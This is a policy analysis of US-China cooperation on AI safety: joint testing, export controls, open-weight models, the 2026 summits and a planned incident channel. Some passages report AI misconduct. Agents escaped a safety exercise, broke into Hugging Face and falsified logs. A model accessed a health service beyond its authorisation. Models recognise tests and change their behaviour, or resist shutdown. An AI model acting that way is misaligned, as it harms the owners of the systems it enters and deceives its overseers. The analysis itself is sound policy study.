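Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. Shared infrastructure is less suitable because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model, although the other partners would be more likely to notice this on a shared cluster than on a private one.

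The ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions. Chinese officials might rate the risks differently, particularly for inspections of data centres. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the IDAIS meetings, so he has a professional interest in finding ways for rivals to cooperate.

The paper acknowledges that it does not compare the benefits of the four areas, which limits what a government can conclude from it. A government that chose projects only by their risk would tend to pick the least useful ones. Protocols, for example, are safe to share partly because nobody learns much from them, whereas a test that finds a dangerous ability in a rival's model could prevent a disaster.

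### Computing power and bioweapon knowledge as test cases

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in a single training run, as the treaty letter of October 2023 proposed, their scientists would need a way to check how much each run had used. Measuring this would probably not teach anyone to build a better model, so it would do little to help the trailing country catch up.

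Protecting secrets is a bigger problem, because an inspector counting chips in a data centre may also see how it is secured, and engineers designing a monitoring device may need to know how the chips work. The Open Skies Treaty offers a partial solution. Its members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so they know in advance how much the visitors can see. Some researchers are likewise designing monitoring devices that do not depend on the details of a particular chip.

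A partner could also build a flaw into the device and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would make cheating harder, though a state with skilled engineers might still hide a flaw.

Suppose the two countries wanted a joint test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers would write questions about the difficult steps and see how well the model answered. The questions themselves would be sensitive, because a weapon-maker could learn from them which steps are hardest and concentrate on those.

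The testers would also need to get the model's best performance, and techniques for doing this can be valuable in themselves. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A precise score also has a drawback, because someone trying to build a dangerous model could use it to measure their progress.

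Each country could avoid most of these problems by writing its own questions, testing its own models and telling the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities drawn up by Chinese, Western and other experts, says that even competitors may find it in their interest to share such thresholds (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

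But each country would then have to take the other's word for the result. Verification research could help, because it partly aims to develop audits whose reported results outsiders can confirm. Other researchers have built early versions of secure computing environments that let a tester examine a model without revealing the test questions. Neither method would show that the questions were hard enough, but both would make cooperation on weapons tests less risky, which is a good reason to begin with verification.

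### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Partners also need to worry about the same things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents, most of which dated from 2023 or later, in April 2024 from a database of digital policy, a Concordia AI report and the publications of leading AI companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people.

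Researchers who read both Chinese and English went through the documents line by line and marked 241 Chinese and 189 American passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how often the coders agreed, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on who did the coding.

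| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
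| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

China and the United States agree most on ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, they often used similar words for different concerns. The concern in a Biden administration executive order was how much AI would add to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offered. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals but treated the subject as forbidden content, like gambling and pornography. A model that refused the questions would pass CAICT's kind of test even if it had the knowledge and a determined user could extract it.

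American documents also discussed persuasion, self-copying and escape from human control far more than Chinese ones. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its 2024 chatbot standard but removed the reference from a later draft. But both countries wanted developers to protect model weights from theft, so Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists.

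Policy in both countries has changed since the study. Executive agencies produced 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in the Biden order, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. In China, TC260's third framework now covers models that deceive testers or resist shutdown. Repeating the study would probably show that China has moved closer to the American position of 2024, while the American government has moved away from it.

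### What experts already share

Researchers share safety work mostly through ordinary publication. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Chinese and American experts also help write reviews of the science. China was among the countries that nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which gives only technical feedback. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were again senior advisers. The United States helped produce the 2024 interim edition but is not on the published list of nominating countries for 2026, although many Americans worked on the text. Eighteen companies reviewed the report, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none was Chinese.

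Chinese companies play a larger part in the *Singapore Consensus*. The first edition, which followed a meeting in April 2025, lists Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin among its leading authors. The 2026 edition came out of a second meeting in May that year and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Fourteen of those listed work for Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also contributed. Concordia AI provided one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat.

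In 2025 the contributors grouped research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. A year later they added a fourth subject, society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also discussed models that recognise a test and change their behaviour, citing a British organisation's tests of an Anthropic model and research from Fudan University in Shanghai. Testers in both countries face this problem and can describe it to each other without disclosing anything that could be used as a weapon.

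The *Consensus* compares such work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI, because aircraft makers work under regulators who can ground an unsafe plane. The *Consensus* also cites Bucknall and colleagues when naming certain risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation, although their paper rates evaluations as one of the harder areas. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents, so the *Consensus* is not independent support for the paper's conclusions.

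Government testers formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU. No Chinese body was a founding member, and CnAISDA did not exist until the following February. In an early joint exercise, the network used two free software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used Inspect, so Chinese and Western testers can use the same tools without belonging to the same network, but they are less likely to learn how the others interpret an unclear result.

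All these projects involve people reading, writing and comparing methods. None has involved an American frontier developer giving Chinese testers access to an unreleased model, or a Chinese developer giving Americans the same access.

### Distillation and limits on access

American companies have a commercial reason to keep Chinese researchers out, because they fear having their models copied through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations of such copying in September 2026. The following month, it protested against a US order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI and against US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not say what the secrets were, so it is unclear whether the sanctions concerned distillation. It credited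 the companies' progress to long-term research and investment.

Distillation complicates safety research because copying a model and testing its safety both involve sending it many questions and keeping the answers. A developer that limits how many questions outsiders can ask protects itself against copying but makes thorough testing harder. It could instead run outsiders' tests on its own computers and share only the scores, but they would have to trust the developer not to alter the results.

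Other restrictions apply regardless of the user's purpose. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies. They also note that it has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. There are reasonable grounds for limiting the release, since attackers could also use the model to find security flaws.

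The American government briefly went further. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but later lifted the restriction, according to *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, an article in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. A rule based on nationality is a blunt way to protect a model because, taken literally, it would exclude a British safety researcher as well as a Chinese competitor.

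### China's export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes what the AI entries cover.

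| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure; models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of Chinese data; powerful agents for defence or core government systems |
| Licence | Weights, source code and architecture of the largest or best models; tools that find software vulnerabilities; highly accurate detectors of AI-generated content |
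| Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence | Open-source release; joint research that uses foreign resources; work on international standards |
| No control | Technology already in the public domain; use of a licensed-category model through an app or an API |

The public could comment on the list until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treats it as a proposal. But exporters must register with the commerce ministry before transferring any listed technology abroad. This requirement took effect immediately and covers transfers that were already under way.

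China's commerce ministry gave safety as a main reason for its planned restrictions on AI exports. Its spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of the technologies against critical infrastructure, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry also said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or getting out of control, in a question-and-answer text reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

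Safety explains only part of the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) separates the controls that mainly protect state security from those that mainly protect intellectual property, and puts frontier models and chip designs in the second group. Chinese officials seem to have concluded that their companies now have technology worth keeping from competitors. American officials have reasoned the same way about chips for years.

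A model would need a licence if it met any of three conditions: at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. The US government set the same computing threshold in the Biden order, but used it to decide which American models developers had to report. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that threshold by 20 October, while four had passed two trillion parameters.

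Because safety is one of the measures in the top-ten condition, a Chinese developer whose model ranked among the ten safest in the world might need permission to share how it was built. The draft also covers detectors of AI-generated content, although Siddiqui and colleagues had found significant agreement on labelling and tracing such content. They had suggested that an American-led industry group on the subject involve Chinese companies.

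Foreign testers could still query a Chinese model through an API, since the ministry does not count this as an export. To study the model's internal workings, they would usually need its weights, and sending those abroad would require a licence for the strongest unpublished models. A joint research project might get a licence automatically, and the ministry says that in most such cases companies could export as soon as they applied. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the system will amount to extra paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source AI. Officials have not yet handled enough applications for anyone to tell.

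The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the Shanghai-based WAICO when they need the technology for joint training, sharing or rule-making. This would give China's own group better access, although China has long criticised exclusive groups in AI.

### Open-weight models as a shared good and a hazard

Chinese laboratories have shared far more through their open-weight models than through any joint project. Researchers abroad can download these models, look for dangerous behaviour, correct it and publish their methods without asking the developer, the Chinese government or their own. When Zhipu released its GLM-130B model, it argued that widening access to language models was a better defence against their harms than restricting it.

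The same freedom helps attackers. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. It adds that some developers are close to releasing open-weight models with scientific abilities that could make a serious biological attack easier.

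Chinese companies have begun to respond by restricting what they release. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". The companies acted after the ministry published its export proposal, so they may have been preparing for the rules as well as worrying about hackers. Withholding weights also allows a company to charge for access.

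The proposal will exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that other companies could rush to release large models before the rules become final. The control was meant partly to stop dangerous technology from spreading, but it could speed up the release of such technology for a few months.

Both sides of the dispute over open release are right about some models. Publishing a model that can't do much harm carries little risk and gives researchers everywhere something to study, but publishing one that could help a novice make a pathogen is a mistake nobody can undo. The decision should depend on the results of tests before release, including tests in which someone deliberately retrains the model to cause harm. Developers can also filter the training data, as the IDAIS scientists recommended in London. The *Singapore Consensus* describes filtering as the safeguard that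 is hardest to remove afterwards. Neither method requires a laboratory to give up open release altogether, but both depend on evaluations that other countries trust.

### What a joint project would have to show

The closest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They showed that the measurements worked and that a visit need not reveal how the weapons were built. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground tests, which came into force in 1990.

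An American and a Chinese developer could try something similar with computing power. Each would do a modest training run and declare how much computing power it used, and the other would check the declaration. In some trials, the developer should secretly use more than it declared and try hard to hide the difference. The partners would have to publish how often this cheating went undetected, because a method that works only when everyone is honest would be useless for a treaty.

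The participants would also have to show that nothing important had leaked. Before the project began, each side could list what it was willing to reveal. Afterwards, its own security experts could try to work out the chip designs, the model weights or the data centre's defences from everything the visitors had received. If the experts succeeded, critics of cooperation would have much better evidence than they have now. Improvement in the rival's models would prove little, because those models are improving anyway.

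Even if the two countries succeeded with computing power, they would need a separate trial to show that they could share safety work on biological weapons. Testers in each country could write their own secret questions, apply them to the same set of open-weight models, which both countries already have, and exchange only a verdict on each model. If the verdicts nearly always matched, each country would have some reason to believe the other's results for models it could not examine, even without seeing the other's questions. If the verdicts often differed, the testers would know that at least one country was missing something, but finding out which might require them to reveal more than they wanted.

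After a joint safety experiment, the developers would still have to use the results. A Chinese and an American company would each need to delay or change a model because of a test that the other country's experts had reason to trust. Until that happens, a joint experiment could succeed technically without changing what either company releases.

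## What Western and Chinese governments have agreed on AI

Since the Bletchley summit, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and, in September 2026, to set up a communication line for warnings about AI incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits what companies in either country may build. Neither government has promised the other that it will make developers act on the results of safety tests, though governments have the power to do so.

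| Date | Agreement or meeting | Who agreed | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI | All UN members, on an American draft | Recommendations only |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | The United States and China | Nothing beyond attending |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | All UN members, on a Chinese draft | Recommendations only |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use them |
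| February 2025 | Paris statement | China and about 60 others, without the United States and Britain | Broad principles |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Trump and Xi | To start a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | Trump and Xi | To meet again in the autumn and set up an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Trump and Xi, by the American account | Human involvement in major military decisions |

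### From Geneva to Paris

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, as Biden and Xi had agreed in California six months earlier. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Two years later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote that the talks had failed to deliver meaningful progress.

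No second round followed while Biden was president, probably for several reasons. China's foreign ministry led its delegation but cannot direct the agencies that supervise developers. Washington would not relax its chip controls to keep the talks going. After Donald Trump won the November election, Chinese officials had little to gain from talks with a government about to leave office.

The United States and China agreed more easily at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Neither resolution covers military uses. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the United States could support a Chinese text that calls for a "non-discriminatory" business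 environment without changing its export rules.

Biden and Xi came closer to a real limit at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had wanted to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. They did not define human control or arrange any way to check it. The statement would still allow a president with only a few minutes to decide to depend entirely on a warning and a list of options prepared by an AI system. It has some value because both leaders are on record as agreeing to it, and their generals know that they are.

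At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not address national security enough. In his speech at the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The statement hardly deals with catastrophic risk, so China's signature is weak evidence that it cared more about that risk than the two countries that refused did.

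### The Beijing summit and the trade negotiators

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, which Fudan University (2026) called the first visit by an American president in nine years. The following Tuesday, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

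Concern about hacking probably explains much of the new American interest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, frontier models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. An administration that disliked safety regulation could therefore take up AI safety as a way to protect banks.

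Organising the talks took four months. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side and that China had not yet decided which ministries would take part. The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, held with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the trade talks and covered AI in one short sentence at the end.

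China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue and said follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It evidently did not count the Geneva talks. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva but apparently no longer ran the talks.

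This arrangement has a clear advantage over the one in Geneva because He Lifeng outranks the ministers whose departments would carry out an agreement, and Bessent can speak directly to Trump. But both men are economic officials who also negotiate over tariffs, farm goods and minerals. Either could offer a concession on AI safety to get something in trade, or let a trade dispute delay the AI talks. Xinhua's summary of their 6 November video call, *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), reports that the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, but does not mention AI.

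### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
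| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and had already begun to call the technology "super intelligence".

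As researchers use the term, it would exclude every existing system from the channel. But Bessent plainly uses it for current models, so the difference in names need not prevent a warning about one of them. It could still cause a dispute about scope. A Chinese official might want to report a wave of deepfakes as an AI incident, and an American official might answer that the channel is only for the most advanced systems.

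The new use of "superintelligence" to mean AI as a whole also confuses the American debate. Trump used the word this way at the Shenzhen summit when he said that superintelligence is "almost completely good". That same month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, asked lawmakers to ban artificial superintelligence, by which she meant the hypothetical system that worries researchers.

The texts nearly match in substance. The governments promise to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither promises to use it when something goes wrong. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what one side would tell the other. The summit also sped up separate work on crisis communication between the two militaries, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued such working groups although the leaders had made no major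 breakthrough. The military group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

A person involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the account's proposals. Under these, the governments would agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would follow if one side failed to report. The last item is the most ambitious, because neither government's text mentions any consequence for failing to report.

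Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say. Beijing does not see a deal with Washington as a substitute for the UN. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, Guo said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

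### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions, since the two countries' interests would not always coincide. China had not publicly said that either subject was on the agenda.

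Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but then spoke only of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation".

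The difference would matter for warships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. A rule about any military decision would seem to forbid this, while a rule about major operations probably would not. Bessent did not say whether an officer could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

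The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". That covers civilian systems as well as weapons but contains no rule about military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no safety mechanism.

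No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since a promise to keep people involved in major operations would fit with what Xi said about human control and extend what he had told Biden about nuclear weapons. But the Chinese government has never published such a rule. Trump told reporters that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards and that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

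Even a published rule might have little effect in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but has little control over it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

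At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology, though he also said that people had to watch it and be careful. That opposition is compatible with a warning line between Washington and Beijing, because such a line regulates no one. It does rule out most of what Beijing says it wants from the UN and nearly everything in the scientists' 2023 treaty letter.

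The round of the AI dialogue that the leaders had promised for November was separate from their own conversation. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had set the round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. Three days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. It is unconfirmed whether officials met on the 27th. If they did not, they missed the first deadline in the September texts, which set no penalty for missing it.

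### An agent breaks into a Chinese network

The negotiators still have much to settle. Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and they escape and break into a Chinese company whose servers hold hospital records. The September texts provide for a line of communication between the two governments but leave every other step of the response open.

Someone has to notice an AI incident before anyone can respond to it. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's August report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

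The new channel would be awkward to use if events happened in the same order. Bessent describes it as a way for each government to notify the other about incidents involving its own models. In the example, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers while officials in Washington knew nothing about it. China would have to call first, to ask whether it was under attack. Neither government has said publicly whether the channel is meant for such questions or how soon the other side must answer.

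Once the American company understood what had happened, it would have to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires this for some incidents, but the reports go to a state emergency office, which does not conduct foreign policy. A company may also delay because it fears lawsuits or hopes to learn more before admitting that it lost control of its agents.

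Officials would then decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call. Experts have proposed very different thresholds:

- Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
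- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thinks word should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects the control of nuclear weapons or comparably critical systems.

In the example, Triolo's trigger would require a call as soon as the company knew its agents were inside the Chinese network, while Chan's would require one only if the hospitals could no longer work. In a real case in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Triolo's trigger would cover such an intrusion in China or the United States, but Chan's probably would not.

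The lower threshold is better for agents because a warning should come before any damage is done. It would also lead to more calls, including false alarms, and with each call a government would be admitting a failure by one of its country's leading companies. Liu Chong's proposal for graded responses suggests a compromise. Technical staff could exchange short notices about any confirmed break-in, and ministers would speak only if an agent had damaged something or was still spreading.

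Public statements do not say who would staff each end of the line, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the talks for the news agency AFP, named this as one of the main open questions, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Bessent and He Lifeng cannot analyse server logs or be on call at all hours. Triolo thinks each country needs technical staff for the purpose, perhaps in its AI safety institution or a new regulator. On the Chinese side, the obvious candidate is CnAISDA, which would probably first need more staff and legal powers.

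A hotline does not guarantee that the other government will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was used for spying, the Pentagon requested a call between the two countries' defence ministers, but China declined.

The hardest step after someone answers is assuring the other government that a deliberate attack is not under way. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would do this. An American official could say that the agents had escaped from a test, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The official would need evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions or proof that the company had shut them down. Those records might reveal how the company trains its models, and the agents at Hugging Face had falsified some of their records.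 Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Before an incident, the two governments could agree on a form of evidence that shows what an agent did without revealing its developer's methods. They could also agree that the developer's government will have the agents stopped within a fixed number of hours and that the victim's government will not retaliate during that time. Neither government has announced such a rule.

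### Chips and domestic politics

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. It also restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad, where they can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry.

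The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. By that forecast, the new rules put about two-fifths of the total at risk, though the effect will depend on how strictly American officials enforce them.

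China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the chip rules violated understandings between Xi and Trump. But the two leaders met, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American manufacturers need. Washington also tightened its chip rules in 2023, two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and China still attended. Chip controls have evidently not stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety.

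US export controls restrict what the governments can agree. An equal cap on the computing power used in a training run would look unequal to Beijing, because the United States would still be working to keep Chinese developers far below it. Checking the cap would also be a problem, because inspectors counting the chips in Chinese data centres would find any that had been smuggled in, and China would be giving Washington evidence for enforcing the controls. A serious agreement on computing power would have to settle what inspectors may do with that evidence.

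Bessent, the American negotiator, also sees competition as a safety measure. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A negotiator who believes this can exchange warnings with China but is unlikely to agree to a limit that might let it catch up.

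American politics had made concessions harder by November. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and newspapers had reported that the head of Nvidia had a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China. Beijing called the accusation a smear. Both developments strengthened the politicians who want tighter restrictions. Trump's officials had also disagreed about the chip rules, though Bessent played this down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that different American agencies have "different practices", implying that Beijing cannot be sure whose promises count.

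The opposition may not make agreement easier. Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, which would go far beyond anything Trump has discussed with Xi. But a lawmaker can support a pause at home and still distrust China. A formal treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try things out first if Washington was slow. California can regulate the many AI companies based there but cannot make a treaty with Beijing.

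Observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, and he is still removing senior officials. He has good reason to want a quiet relationship with Washington until the congress, which would explain his patience over the chips. The congress probably also makes him cautious about large concessions, since accepting limits on Chinese AI while the chip controls stayed in place would be hard to defend at home. The trade truce that protects the talks runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi and Trump expect to meet once more before that date, in Miami in December.

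Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks the American lead also helps, because Trump's confidence in it makes him freer to approve talks. Both may be right, because feeling safely ahead makes it easier for a country to discuss accidents, but a rival that hopes to overtake it will not accept rules that preserve the gap.

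### Warnings without shared limits

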